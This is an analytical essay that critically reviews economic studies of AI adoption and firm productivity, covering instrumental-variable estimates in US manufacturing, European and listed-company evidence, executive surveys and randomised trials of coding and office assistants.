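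The order in which controls are added affects how much each one seems to explain. IT capital and cloud spending appear to account for 2 points, but McElheran and colleagues added them before employment, and big plants spend more on computers. They added management after employment, which made it look less important. In the American management surveys of 2010 and 2015, Bloom and colleagues found that the typical plant at the 25th percentile of management scores had about 50 employees, while the typical plant at the 75th had about 120. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher had 73 log points more total output, but only 3.6 points more output per worker when compared with plants with similar inputs. If McElheran and colleagues had added management first, management would probably have seemed to explain much of AI's advantage, simply because well-managed plants are large. Only the coefficient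 in the last row would be the same in any order.

Descriptive analytics serves the same purpose here as pencils did in the German wage data. Its first coefficient implies that a plant with one standard deviation more of these tools has 75% more value added, which is more than dashboards could plausibly cause. Large plants have more dashboards, and with every control in place the coefficient falls to 0.015. The positive coefficients on AI in the first two rows are much smaller than the first coefficient on descriptive analytics, so they are no evidence that AI made these plants more productive.

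The estimate in the last row is still biased. If management scores were as noisy in 2021 as in 2010, controlling for them removed only about half of management's influence. If the whole one-point fall in the fourth row came from management, a score measured without noise would have lowered the estimate by roughly another point, to a loss of a little over 2%.

### An instrument based on expertise

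McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable to deal with factors they could not observe. The survey asked what had prevented or delayed the use of AI, and 12% of plants named a lack of expertise. The instrument is whether a plant did *not* give this answer. The researchers argue that expertise makes AI easier to adopt, but that knowing about AI has little to do with knowing how to run a factory. Most of the plant managers who answered had been there for more than five years, so their employers are unlikely to have chosen them for their AI skills.

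Plants that did not name expertise had slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations. They also had 6.4 log points less value added than similar plants with the same employment. If the instrument affects productivity only through AI, dividing one figure by the other gives AI's effect:

*effect of one standard deviation more AI = −0.064 ÷ 0.083 ≈ −0.77 log points*

Adding capital stock, which changes the measure from labour productivity to TFP, brings the estimate to −0.587, a loss of 44%. The margin of error runs from 13% to 65%. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports a loss of around 60 percentage points. That figure comes from the earlier version, in which the researchers treated log points as percentages.

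The estimate applies only to marginal adopters, about 3% of the plants. Compared with the average plant, they were 42% more likely to belong to a firm with several plants and 23% more likely to spend an above-average amount on cloud computing. But they were 60% less likely to keep most of their information in digital form, and 48% less likely to share a site with headquarters. McElheran and colleagues suggest that these plants did badly because they had little good data for the AI to learn from and little support from senior managers.

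That would favour the third view, as would the differences between types of plant. The estimated loss of labour productivity was 54% across all plants, 76% at plants at least 25 years old, and 33% at continuous-flow plants, where it was not statistically significant. However, the gap between 54% and 33% could be due to chance, and all three estimates depend on the instrument.

There are good reasons to distrust it.

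The shares of plants that named each obstacle add up to 100%, so each plant seems to have given one answer. Of the plants that did not name expertise, about half named cost and a third said they had no use for AI. A plant that names cost may be short of money because it is unproductive, while a plant that names expertise may already have a use for AI in mind and the money to pay for it. If so, the plants that named expertise would have been more productive even without AI, and a difference of 6 points would be enough to produce the result.

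The other estimates from the same instrument fit this explanation. They imply that one standard deviation more AI reduces a plant's profit by $11.3 million, as much as the average plant earns, and its workforce by 43%. Such large losses from cameras and forecasting software are implausible. Without the division, the figures show only that plants that named expertise were about $0.9 million more profitable than the rest and had about 5% more workers. They may simply have been the more successful plants.

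The instrument also partly measures AI use itself. About 6% of the plants that did not name expertise said AI was already in wide or growing use on site. Their AI index was 0.6 standard deviations higher than that of other plants, which accounts for nearly half of the instrument's link with AI (0.06 × 0.6 ≈ 0.04, out of 0.083). McElheran and colleagues used this answer as an alternative instrument and estimated a slightly positive effect, not distinguishable from zero. They take this as a sign that using the survey question as an instrument does not automatically produce an estimated loss, but it also shows how much the result depends on which answer they choose.

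One of two further checks tested whether a lack of AI expertise was a sign of general incompetence. If it were, the plants that named it should have been less productive, but they were more productive. This rules out one kind of bias but not the kind described above, which runs in the opposite direction.

The more ambitious check used two groups in which the instrument had no detectable link with AI use. These were job shops, which make small custom orders and so give an AI system few repeated cases to learn from, and single-plant firms, which are often too small for AI to be profitable. If expertise affects productivity only through AI, plants in these groups should be equally productive whichever obstacle they named. The differences were small, at −2.1 log points in job shops and −1.1 in single-plant firms. But the margins of error are about 6 points either way, so neither result rules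 out the 6.4-point difference found in the main sample, and the check could easily have missed an effect of expertise that doesn't come through AI.

Measurement error alone cannot explain why the instrumented estimate of 44% is so much larger than the 1.3% from the ordinary regression. An instrument does correct for random errors in the AI index, and McElheran and colleagues give this as one reason for the gap. But for errors alone to shrink a coefficient of −0.587 to −0.013, about 98% of the remaining variation in the index would have to be noise. Both results can be right only if marginal adopters are very different from other users, which is the researchers' main explanation. In the December 2025 version, they no longer present the estimate as definitive evidence of cause and effect. I would not use 44% as a measure of AI's effect on a factory, even one badly prepared for it.

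The study also estimates that plants without AI gain about 40% in labour productivity when other plants of the same firm use it. If plants share the benefits of AI, comparing users with non-users inside one firm would understate its effect, because the non-users would be gaining too. But the instrument for this estimate is the number of a firm's other plants that did not name expertise as an obstacle. That number is larger for firms that own more plants, so the estimate may include other advantages of belonging to a big company.

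### The same firms before and after

A second dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. Its measure of AI includes only specific AI technologies, not the questions about business functions. McElheran and colleagues used firm fixed effects and assumed that practically no firm used AI in 2012, so they treated any AI a firm had in 2017 as new.

Value added at firms with one standard deviation more AI fell by 1.9% relative to other firms, after controls for employment, machinery and several kinds of IT spending. Their sales fell by 2.6%. Profits also fell, though the evidence for that is weaker.

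This is the study's most useful estimate of AI's early effect, because it does not depend on the instrument and a firm's lasting advantages cannot explain it. On the first view, a positive gap should shrink once researchers remove such advantages, but there is no reason for it to turn negative. The second view explains the negative gap, because adopting AI uses up staff time and disrupts production. McElheran and colleagues think that much of the loss was real disruption and not just investment missing from the accounts. They cite a rise in half-finished goods at plants with more AI, which suggests that production was no longer running smoothly, but that finding depends on the instrument.

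Fixed effects do not rule out one obvious alternative explanation. A firm that was losing customers between 2012 and 2017 might have bought AI to cut its costs. Its value added would have fallen relative to other firms, and the regression would wrongly attribute that fall to AI.

The loss was smaller at firms that put more emphasis on new products and new markets, and it varied strongly with firm age. The next table shows the effect, in log points, of one standard deviation more AI at firms of different ages, calculated from the published coefficients.

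| Age of firm | Change in value added, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in labour productivity, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| 10 years | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 25 years | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| 50 years | −4.1 | 0.0 |

In these figures, AI use was associated with gains at firms younger than about 13 years and losses at older ones. The third view predicts this, since young firms have fewer old routines and machines that could conflict with AI. Selection could produce a similar pattern, because young firms that installed AI before 2017 were probably ambitious and growing, while old ones may have been trying to reverse a decline.

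McElheran and colleagues report that over the four years after 2017, firms with one standard deviation more AI increased their employment by 0.8% more than other firms, their revenue by 0.5% and their labour productivity by 0.3%. They also report productivity growth of roughly 2% among younger businesses. That figure is the coefficient before adjusting for age, so it strictly applies to a one-year-old firm. The gain for a ten-year-old firm is 0.8%.

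The J-curve predicts this pattern of a loss followed by faster growth, but the recovery is small. A gain of 0.3% makes up less than a fifth of the earlier 1.9% loss, and at that pace firms would need more than 20 years to get back to where they started. Growth may speed up, but the data end too early to tell.

The two halves of the curve also come from different methods. The loss is estimated by comparing each firm with itself over time, while the growth figures compare AI users with other firms in the same industry that started with similar size or productivity. Better-run firms would tend to grow faster with or without AI, so the first view can explain the recovery about as well as the second.

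The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021. Suppose 2 in every 100 AI users lost a fifth of their productivity and then closed, and no other firms closed. Leaving out those two would raise the users' average growth by 0.4 points, about as much as the estimated gain. McElheran and colleagues accept that their long-run results are less secure than their short-run ones and are probably too favourable to AI.

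### Did AI weaken management at older plants?

McElheran and colleagues used the 2021 survey to examine management as an outcome as well as a control. Using the expertise instrument again, they estimated that one standard deviation more AI lowered the management scores of plants at least 25 years old by 0.83 standard deviations relative to younger plants. The decline was in how plants monitored production and set targets.

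One plausible mechanism is that the plant loses its workers' knowledge of the production line. In many factories, workers write problems on a whiteboard, review performance figures together and know the day's target. Managers may let these habits lapse if an AI system takes over the monitoring.

Their claim that this decline explains roughly half of the TFP loss at older plants comes from multiplying it by an estimate of what management is worth:

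*0.83 × 0.477 ≈ 0.40 log points, or a loss of 32%*

The paper then compares this with an estimated total loss of 68%. The units in this calculation do not match, because the 0.83 is in standard deviations, while the 0.477 almost certainly refers to the whole management scale, from none of the practices to all of them.

The 0.477 comes from an experiment in India. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants and measured management as the fraction of 38 practices that each plant used. The consulting raised this fraction by 38 percentage points. The plants had initially used between 8% and 55% of the practices, so the standard deviation was at most about 24 points. If each standard deviation raised productivity by 0.477 log points, productivity at these plants should have more than doubled. The published version reports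 that it rose by 17% in the first year.

McElheran and colleagues repeat the calculation with an American estimate, and there the units are certain. Bloom and colleagues' slope of 0.209 is for the full range of the management score, from 0 to 1, and one standard deviation is only 0.172. Doubling the slope to allow for measurement error, as McElheran and colleagues do, gives:

*0.83 × 0.172 × 0.418 ≈ 0.06 log points, or a loss of 6%*

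The total loss in the same units is 1.13 log points, so weaker management explains about a twentieth of it. The 0.83 also cannot be on the 0-to-1 scale, because the average plant scored about 0.6 and could not have fallen that far. The earlier version and MIT Sloan put management's share at one third, but that figure has the same fault. It differs from the later figure of a half only because the researchers switched from dividing log points to dividing percentages.

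The paper makes the same mistake when it defends the size of the 44% loss. It notes that in the Indian experiment, a one-standard-deviation improvement in management raised productivity by about 60%. One standard deviation on the American scale would correspond to a gain of about 9%, which makes a 44% loss from AI look much more unusual.

Even the decline in management is uncertain. McElheran and colleagues compared plants in a single year, so they did not observe any plant dropping these practices. Their instrument is also weaker for older plants than for the full sample. Before it is divided by the instrument's effect on AI use, the result is a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations in management scores between older plants that named expertise as their obstacle and older plants that did not. The plants that named cost may have been slightly worse managed all along. In the ordinary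 regressions, plants with more structured management of production used more AI.

Greater AI use was associated with wider awareness of production targets at younger plants (a coefficient of 0.25) and almost no change at older ones (−0.04). Reviews of performance indicators by ordinary workers increased with AI use at younger plants (0.17) and decreased at older ones (−0.11). For these two practices, most of the gap between old and young plants comes from improvement at the young ones.

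If AI had changed management in either direction by 2021, controlling for the 2021 management score removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The corrected calculation suggests that this matters less than the researchers believed, but it could still shift an estimate as small as −1.3%. Some plants also answered the 2010 or 2015 survey, probably before they had any AI. Their earlier scores would make a better control, and comparing them with the 2021 scores would show whether older plants abandoned their routines after adopting AI.

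## Estimates from Europe and from listed companies

European studies of AI cover shops, offices and service firms as well as factories, but they have less information about how each firm works. The main ones control for IT and staff skills but not for management or process redesign, so they can test only part of the first view, that adopters lead because they were better equipped to begin with.

### What is left after adding skills and IT

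Business survey answers are confidential, so researchers cannot easily pool them across countries. The OECD instead wrote a single statistical program that experts in each country ran on their own data. Calvino and Fontanelli used this method in 11 countries, with data from before the boom in generative AI. AI users tended to be more productive than other firms, but in several countries the gap shrank or disappeared once the comparison accounted for skills, infrastructure and other technologies.

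Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, extended the work to 15 countries and four other technologies, including robotics and 3D printing. They concluded that skills and digitalisation explain part of adopters' lead, particularly for AI. Calvino (2026), in *AI, human capital and productivity*, reported that with controls for these factors, AI users kept a statistically significant lead in only two countries.

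That count makes AI look worse than the evidence justifies. If AI users in every country were really 2.7 log points ahead, as in the French estimate after controls, and every country's data were as noisy as the French data, only about 15% of countries would show a statistically significant lead. But several national samples are much larger than the French one, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

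The French data also separate firms that buy AI from firms that develop their own. The table gives each group's lead in labour productivity over other firms, in log points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Group | Share of firms | Lead with basic controls | Lead after adding skills, IT and 2011 productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 11.4% | 4.7 (2.8) | 2.7 (2.8) |
| Buyers | 9.9% | 4.5 (3.0) | 2.2 (3.0) |
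| Developers | 3.2% | 12.5 (4.8) | 10.6 (5.3) |

Calvino and Fontanelli conclude that selection largely explains the lead of AI users in general, but not that of developers. Yet the extra controls took about 2 points off every group's lead, and developers stayed significantly ahead because they started with a bigger one. The difference between 10.6 and 2.2 could also be due to chance, and the groups overlap, since more than half of the developers also buy AI.

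If the difference is real, it fits the third view. Among developers, 59% employ IT specialists, compared with 16% of other firms, and firms may need such staff to raise their productivity with AI. Another possibility is that some developers sell AI, so their high productivity reflects a popular product rather than better use of the technology. Calvino and Fontanelli considered both explanations and favoured the first.

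Large firms accounted for most of the average lead. Among firms with at least 250 employees, AI users were about 18 log points ahead of non-users before the extra controls and about 11 points ahead after them. Among firms with 20 to 49 employees, AI users were about 3 points behind after the controls. Each of these figures combines two imprecise coefficients, but together they suggest that a single average describes few French firms well.

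### Which came first?

Whether these controls remove a bias or part of AI's effect depends on whether firms had the skills and systems before they adopted AI. Some evidence suggests that they did. Calvino describes French research that found computer engineers were a key driver of predictive AI adoption, including outside the IT industry. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found that digital infrastructure and firm size predicted the adoption of most advanced technologies in Denmark, while the role of workforce education varied by technology. Neither finding rules out that firms also hire more engineers and buy more software after adopting AI.

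A researcher can avoid having to choose by finding something outside the firm that changes its use of AI but not its other technology, though such factors are hard to find.

### Fibre along gas pipelines

In *AI unbound*, Bilgin and Ottaviano (2026) used the spread of Turkey's natural gas network to estimate the effects of AI adoption. Fibre-optic cables run alongside the pipelines, so districts that got gas also got faster internet. Planners chose the routes to distribute energy rather than to serve firms that wanted AI. Bilgin and Ottaviano found that better connections increased AI adoption between 2021 and 2024, especially among small and medium-sized firms. Their instrumental-variable estimates imply that this adoption raised labour productivity and exports.

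The routes are a convincing source of variation in internet speed. They are much less convincing as a source of variation in AI alone, because a firm with fast internet can also sell online, move its records to the cloud, and hold meetings with distant customers. The resulting error is:

*estimated effect − true effect = what fibre adds to productivity without AI ÷ what fibre adds to AI use*

Suppose fibre raises the share of firms using AI by 5 percentage points and average productivity by 1%. The method attributes the whole 1% gain to the 5% of firms that adopted AI because of fibre, so it estimates that AI makes a firm 20% more productive. If half of the gain came from online sales, AI's effect is 10%. The error is large because the method attributes a small benefit spread over all firms to the few that adopted AI.

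There is evidence that fibre has such benefits. Demir and Grover, in *Do Investments in Digital Infrastructure Improve Employment Outcomes?*, found that fibre broadband in Turkey raised formal employment and wages, mainly in occupations that people can do remotely. Remote work needs a good connection but not AI. *The Impact of Broadband Adoption on Firm Productivity*, also about Turkish firms, reports that gains from broadband depend on how well firms and industries can use digital tools, so the direct benefit probably varies between firms too.

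Pipelines that arrived before firms had much AI would be a useful check. If fibre also raised productivity then, the estimate for 2021 to 2024 includes effects other than AI's.

Fibre is also a complement to AI, since a firm can hardly use cloud-based AI over a slow connection. Even if fibre had no other benefit, the estimate would measure AI's effect at firms that have just got fast internet, not at firms that still lack it.

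### American peers

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated a 4% gain using data from more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, with American adoption rates as the instrument. They found no short-run reduction in employment and attributed the gain to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker.

However, American adoption rates may also reflect how useful other digital technology is in a line of business. If American insurers of a certain size use a lot of AI, they probably also use a lot of cloud computing and data analysis. European insurers of that size have the same reasons to buy all three. The instrument would then be correlated with European firms' use of cloud computing and data analysis as well as AI, and the 4% estimate would include some of the effect of those other technologies.

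Capital deepening would be expected in that case, because firms undergoing general modernisation invest more per worker. But AI might also have prompted the investment, which would make the gain from the additional capital part of AI's effect. The finding does not distinguish between these two explanations.

OODA Loop's *How AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* reproduces a summary in which the researchers report "substantially stronger productivity gains" at firms that invest in intangible assets and staff skills, as the third view predicts. Medium and large firms also gained more, and since British management scores rise with firm size, these larger gains may partly reflect better management. The evidence that software, data and training complement AI would be stronger if the spending on them clearly came before AI adoption, because a firm whose AI project is going well has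 good reason to spend more on all three.

Calvino and Fontanelli also used outside variation to estimate AI's effect on productivity, but only for firms that develop AI. They used the share of IT workers in each French industry in 2011, before AI was common, to predict which firms would develop AI by 2018, and estimated this equation jointly with one for productivity. Without controls for the firm's own IT and skills, this method raised the estimated effect of developing AI from 16 to 31 log points. With those controls, it raised the estimate from 12 to 16 log points, and the 16-point estimate was only weakly significant.

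The correction raises the estimate, whereas the first view predicts that removing selection would shrink it. But industries with many IT workers in 2011 had a head start in every digital technology of the following decade, and controlling for each firm's 2018 IT accounts for only part of that head start.

### Italian firms and the definition of AI

Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, studied Italian firms with at least 50 employees. Without an instrumental variable, they compared changes at adopters with changes at other firms. They found that AI adoption raised labour productivity and profitability. Adopters employed more white-collar staff and fewer blue-collar workers, with no detectable change in total employment.

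New managers who modernised the whole company could produce the same result, as in other before-and-after comparisons. Italian adopters were larger and had higher labour costs than other firms, so they may also have had more reason to reorganise.

Another problem is that the survey question, about how important AI was to the firm's activities, gave as examples "cloud computing, predictive and/or generative artificial intelligence, robotics". A manufacturer that had moved its accounts to the cloud, or installed a robot, could correctly tick the box for firms already adopting AI. For such firms, the study measures IT infrastructure itself, so it is not an omitted factor that distorts AI's effect. No control variable can fix this, because the answers don't show which of the technologies a firm had in mind.

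About 11% of firms said they were adopting AI, and another 28% planned to do so within two years. Firms that planned to adopt AI are a better comparison group for adopters than the third of firms that called AI unimportant, because they were at least interested in the same technologies. But adopters might have adopted AI earlier because they already had better systems.

### What companies tell their investors

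Large listed companies publish much more about themselves. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the annual reports that 510 large American companies filed with the stock-market regulator between 2016 and 2025. They used a language model to score each company's use of AI from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (deeply embedded across the business), based on the passages about AI. In 2025, 21% of companies scored 4 or 5, and two-thirds of those were technology firms.

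Using firm fixed effects, Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI and revenue per employee. But outside the technology sector, compared with a score of 1, a company's net profit margin was 2.7 percentage points lower at a score of 3, which indicates that it was still piloting AI, and 12.6 points higher at a score of 5. They call this a J-curve.

The initial dip shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer significant when companies were compared only with others in the same sector and year. The later rise remained, at 15 points, but only 19 companies outside the technology sector had reached the top score.

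A bigger problem is that the scoring scheme uses financial success to measure AI adoption. To score 5, a company's report must present AI as "a core component of the firm's strategy and financial performance". Suppose two retailers use the same AI forecasting system, and one has a record year while the other loses money. The first is more likely to tell investors that AI is central to its results. If it did, it would get the higher score, and the regression would attribute its record year to AI. Yu and colleagues treat their results as correlations and list management quality among the factors that change over time and that they could not control for.

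Their figures on stock-market value show how easily such a factor can distort estimates from a small group of companies. Outside the technology sector, companies with the top score appeared to be worth about 23% less, relative to their assets, than the same companies at a score of 1. Leaving out two firms reduced the gap from 23 to 13 log points. Align Technology, which makes dental products, suffered from weak demand, and the payroll company Paycom struggled to win new customers, while both were adopting more AI. Firm fixed effects adjust only for a company's permanent traits, so they could not correct for these bad years.

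### Does AI create organisation capital?

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used employees' résumés to count people who work on AI, which avoids relying on what companies say about their own success. They found that companies investing in AI grew, mainly by developing new products. According to Calvino and Fontanelli's summary, an earlier version of the paper found no effect on the growth of sales per worker or TFP. Both results can be true, because a company that doubles both its sales and its staff has grown without becoming more productive.

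Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not in the decade before. Long (2026) gives the size of the association in *Fact of the Week*. At companies whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more, sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024, and TFP by 7.5 points more, or roughly one point a year.

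The lack of any link before 2018 is evidence against the first view. If ambitious managers both hire AI specialists and raise productivity in other ways, hiring and productivity should have been linked then too. This evidence is not decisive, since AI specialists of the early 2010s did different work and perhaps worked for a different kind of manager. But a lasting difference in quality between companies can't easily explain why the link appeared only later.

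Job cuts could also produce part of the result. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 10 of whom work on AI, and closes a weak division with 100 people and almost no sales. Its share of AI workers rises from 1% to 1.1%, and its sales per worker rise by about 11%, although nobody has used AI for anything new. Long reports that offshoring and acquisitions do not explain the findings. This addresses some changes of this kind, but not ordinary closures.

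Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to organisation capital, which they measure in a new way, using job descriptions to identify work that leaves the firm with lasting knowledge of its own. For example, an analyst's forecast of next week's sales is useful for a week, while a forecasting system built for every branch remains useful to the company after the analyst has gone. By their measure, 58% of AI jobs build organisation capital, compared with 31% of other jobs, and jobs of this kind account for the productivity gains.

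Unlike measures based on administrative spending, this one does not count a lawsuit or an expensive head office as organisation capital. But a job description shows what someone worked on, not the quality of the work. And a company that has already decided to redesign its processes may hire AI specialists to carry out the plan. Whether the new processes count as an effect of AI depends on whether the company would have redesigned them with older software.

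Babina reports in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains were especially strong at companies that started with less organisation capital. This fits poorly with the third view, because if organisation capital had to be in place before companies could benefit from AI, those with the most of it should have gained the most. The finding makes more sense if AI helps companies build the organisation capital they lack.

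### Controlling for something AI creates

If AI creates organisation capital, a researcher who holds that capital constant will underestimate AI's effect, and can even get the sign wrong. Suppose AI makes any firm 7 points more productive, 2 of them directly and 5 by adding 10 units of organisation capital. Good managers make a firm 10 points more productive, 5 of them by adding 10 units of organisation capital and 5 in other ways. Among firms with 10 added units, those with only AI are then 3 points less productive than those with only good managers, so AI appears to reduce productivity.

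| Type of firm | Organisation capital before AI | Organisation capital now | Productivity now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary managers, no AI | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary managers, AI | 0 | 10 | 107 |
| Good managers, no AI | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Good managers, AI | 10 | 20 | 117 |

Suppose also that 80% of adopters have good managers, compared with 40% of other firms. With no controls, the gap between the two groups is 7 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 11 points. This estimate is too high, for the reason given in the first view.

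Controlling for current organisation capital makes AI appear to reduce productivity by 3 points, for two reasons. First, the control removes the 5 points that AI adds through organisation capital, which on its own would leave a gain of 2 points. Second, the control compares firms whose managers differ. If an AI user and a non-user each have 10 units of organisation capital, the user got its capital from AI and the non-user got it from good managers, who also add 5 points to productivity in other ways. Statisticians call this second error collider bias, and it would occur even if firms had been given AI at random.

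Controlling for organisation capital from before AI solves both problems. It compares 107 with 100 and 117 with 110, and both comparisons give the right answer of 7.

The example assumes that old organisation capital shows exactly which firms have good managers, and that only AI has changed since. Real data fit these assumptions less well. If some firms had hired better managers after the first measurement and then bought AI, the estimate would again be too high.

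Calvino and Fontanelli's two estimates for all AI users are 4.7 and 2.7 log points. Even the lower one could be too high, because both regressions omit management. It could also be too low, because the controls for IT and skills do not predate AI. AI's effect may therefore lie outside the range between the two estimates.

### Asking executives directly

Some economists ask managers what AI did instead of comparing firms. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives around the end of 2025. With this method, a firm's good management does not inflate the estimated effect of AI, provided its executives can separate what AI contributed from everything else.

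The answers suggest that this is difficult. Executives said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. The survey also asked how AI had changed revenue and the number of employees. Subtracting the change in employees from the change in revenue gives an average gain in revenue per worker of only 0.6%. For 2026, executives expected a gain of 3.0% when asked directly, but their answers on revenue and employees implied 1.8%.

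Baslandze and colleagues think the gap reflects a delay before better work turns into sales. They note that the 1.8% reported for 2025 matches the 1.8% implied for 2026, as it would if the 2025 improvement reached revenue a year later. This resembles the second view, except that the delay is in sales rather than in the accounts. However, the 2026 figure was a forecast by the same executives who reported the 2025 figure, and they would have given much the same answers if they were simply too optimistic about AI.

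The answer categories are also coarse for effects this small. The lowest option above "little to no change" was 1 to 5%, which the researchers counted as 3%. An executive who believed that AI had raised revenue by 0.7% had to choose between these options. Baslandze and colleagues tried other values for each category and still found the gap between the two measures, but changing the values cannot recover differences that the executives could not report.

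The executives' past forecasts of their own firms' sales were close to the actual figures, which is some reason to trust their estimates of AI's effect. But executives find out when a sales forecast is wrong, and they get no such feedback on AI's effect because nobody observes what sales would have been without it.

Yotzov and colleagues (2026) carried out a large international survey of managers at about the same time. Baslandze and colleagues report that its findings broadly agree with their own, with small changes in productivity so far and moderate ones expected. This agreement makes a chance result less likely, but it does not show that managers can isolate AI's contribution, because managers in many countries may share the same hopes and read the same news.

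### Why the results differ so much

Babina argues that measures of AI differ in what they capture, such as whether a firm invents AI or uses it, and whether it builds skills in-house or buys them from outside. The studies also differ in the outcomes they examine and the length of time they cover.

| Study | What counts as AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calvino and Fontanelli | A yes in a French technology survey | 2.7 log points more value added per worker, not significant |
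| Aldasoro and colleagues | AI use reported in a European investment survey | 4% higher labour productivity |
| Babina and colleagues | Growth in the share of staff with AI skills | About 1 point faster productivity growth a year per standard deviation |
| Yu and colleagues | Annual reports, scored by a language model | No link with revenue per employee |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Whatever executives attribute to AI | 0.6% more revenue per worker in 2025 |

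Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. The executives' 0.6% is an average over all firms, including the roughly 40% that had not invested in AI. If those firms gained nothing, the others gained about 1% in a single year. Several such years would add up to the 4% estimated for Europe.

French firms that developed their own AI and the companies Babina and colleagues studied both employed AI specialists, and both did well. French firms that bought AI, and so needed no such staff, showed no clear gain. A study that counts AI workers will mostly miss firms that only buy AI, so it may find larger gains than a survey that includes them.

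The two studies of listed American companies differ partly in timing. Yu and colleagues compared a company's AI score mainly with its revenue per employee in the same year. Babina and colleagues measured growth over six years and found that gains built up gradually, so a same-year comparison could easily miss them. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, which covers Irish firms from 2013 to 2024, also found delayed gains, but they were small and short-lived on average. Such brief gains fit poorly with the J-curve, in which the later gains should last for years.

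Researchers disagree about the role of capital. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute Europe's gains to more capital per worker, but capital explains only about 15% of the gains that American executives reported. In a later version of the American study, Baslandze, McClure and colleagues suggest that adopting AI mostly means "renting intangible capital". A chatbot subscription, for example, does not add to a firm's recorded capital. If European firms were also renting their AI, the extra capital that Aldasoro and colleagues found must have been something other than AI, and their instrument may have picked up a broader increase in investment.

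The estimate for Spain is an outlier. *Does AI boost firm productivity?* used language models to look for signs of AI use on the websites of 62,525 Spanish firms, and estimated that adopters had 48% more value added than comparable firms. This is total value added, not value added per worker, so any remaining difference in firm size would inflate it. A firm that advertises AI on its website is also likely to have a modern website, a marketing department and something digital to sell. Unless the study's instrument removes all of these advantages, the estimate includes their effects as well as AI's.

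## What randomised experiments show

A randomised experiment assigns AI by chance, so good managers are about as common in the group that gets it as in the group that doesn't. The same is true of every other trait, measured or not. This removes confounding among the participants, so if the group with AI later does better by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to AI.

However, the lottery does not decide which firms take part. In the earlier invented example, where AI adds 10 points in well-managed firms and nothing in the rest, a lottery among all firms would give an estimate of 5 points. A lottery among volunteers would give 8 if four in five of them were well managed. A lottery among the staff of a single firm would give 10 or 0, depending on the firm, and no one could tell from the data that another firm would have had a different result.

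Firms that host experiments are rarely typical. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the 66 large companies in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* when each could buy at most 300 licences for the office assistant Copilot. Even among these keen companies, the average worker with a licence used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one company and 75% at another. The experiment randomly assigned licences only among workers within each company, so it can't show why use differed between companies.

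### When workers get AI

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed lotteries at three companies in 2022 and 2023. The software developers who won got GitHub Copilot, a separate product that suggests code as they type. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, pieces of work that a developer submits for review.

The table shows the estimated increase among developers who used the tool, with standard errors in brackets. The last column compares developers before and after they chose to start using the tool, without using the lottery.

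| Company | Developers | Winners' head start | Estimate from the lottery | Estimate without the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | About 8 months | 27% (13) | 8% (2) |
| Accenture | 320 | About 5 months | 18% (19) | 53% (9) |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Up to 6 weeks | 54% (43) | 2% (2) |
| Combined | | | 26% (10) | 6% (2) |

The combined estimate gives more weight to more precise results, so Microsoft's result gets nearly two-thirds of the weight and the electronics manufacturer's only 6%. The 26% figure therefore mostly reflects one software company, which owns GitHub and employs two of the researchers.

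The last column shows estimates that rely on people's own choices about using AI, which can rarely be compared with experimental ones. The last column's estimate is larger than the lottery estimate at Accenture but smaller at the other two companies, which suggests that selection does not always make AI look better. This evidence is weak because the lottery estimates are very imprecise and the two methods average over different developers. It also concerns which workers within a firm choose AI, which may have little to do with which firms choose it.

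Companies do not always keep to an experiment's design. Microsoft's trial ended early because developers in the control group asked for the tool. A second trial at Accenture failed when layoffs affected 42% of its participants. Its rough estimate was a fall of 39%, with a standard error of 37, and including it would lower the combined figure to 21%.

The quality of the code may also have depended on the company. At Microsoft, developers who used the tool had a larger share of their work approved by reviewers. At Accenture, users compiled their code much more often, but a smaller share of those attempts succeeded. Cui and colleagues treat this contrast as tentative, and three companies are too few to show whether management or processes caused it.

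The company in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) introduced an AI assistant in stages and did not randomise who received it first, but many summaries also count the study as an experiment. Hazan (2026), in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*, does so when reporting that the assistant helped 5,172 support agents resolve 14% more issues per hour. Comparing early and late recipients isolates the assistant's effect only if the early ones would not have improved faster without it. They might have if, for example, managers had started with the teams most ready for change.

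### Lotteries among colleagues leave the process alone

In the office trial, workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% reduction, but no less time in meetings. A worker can answer email differently without asking anyone, but to shorten a meeting, everyone in it has to agree.

The 3.6-hour figure is probably too high. The saving across everyone who won a licence was 1.3 hours, and the researchers' method attributes all of it to regular users, although people who used Copilot less often may also have saved time.

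A trial that randomises individual workers can measure what a tool does within the existing process, but it will miss gains that require a whole department to change. In the Copilot trial, the median participant worked in a team where only 12% of colleagues had the tool, so companies had little reason to reorganise the team around it. An insurer in such a trial, for example, could hardly abolish the manager's signature only for the claims handlers who were given a licence.

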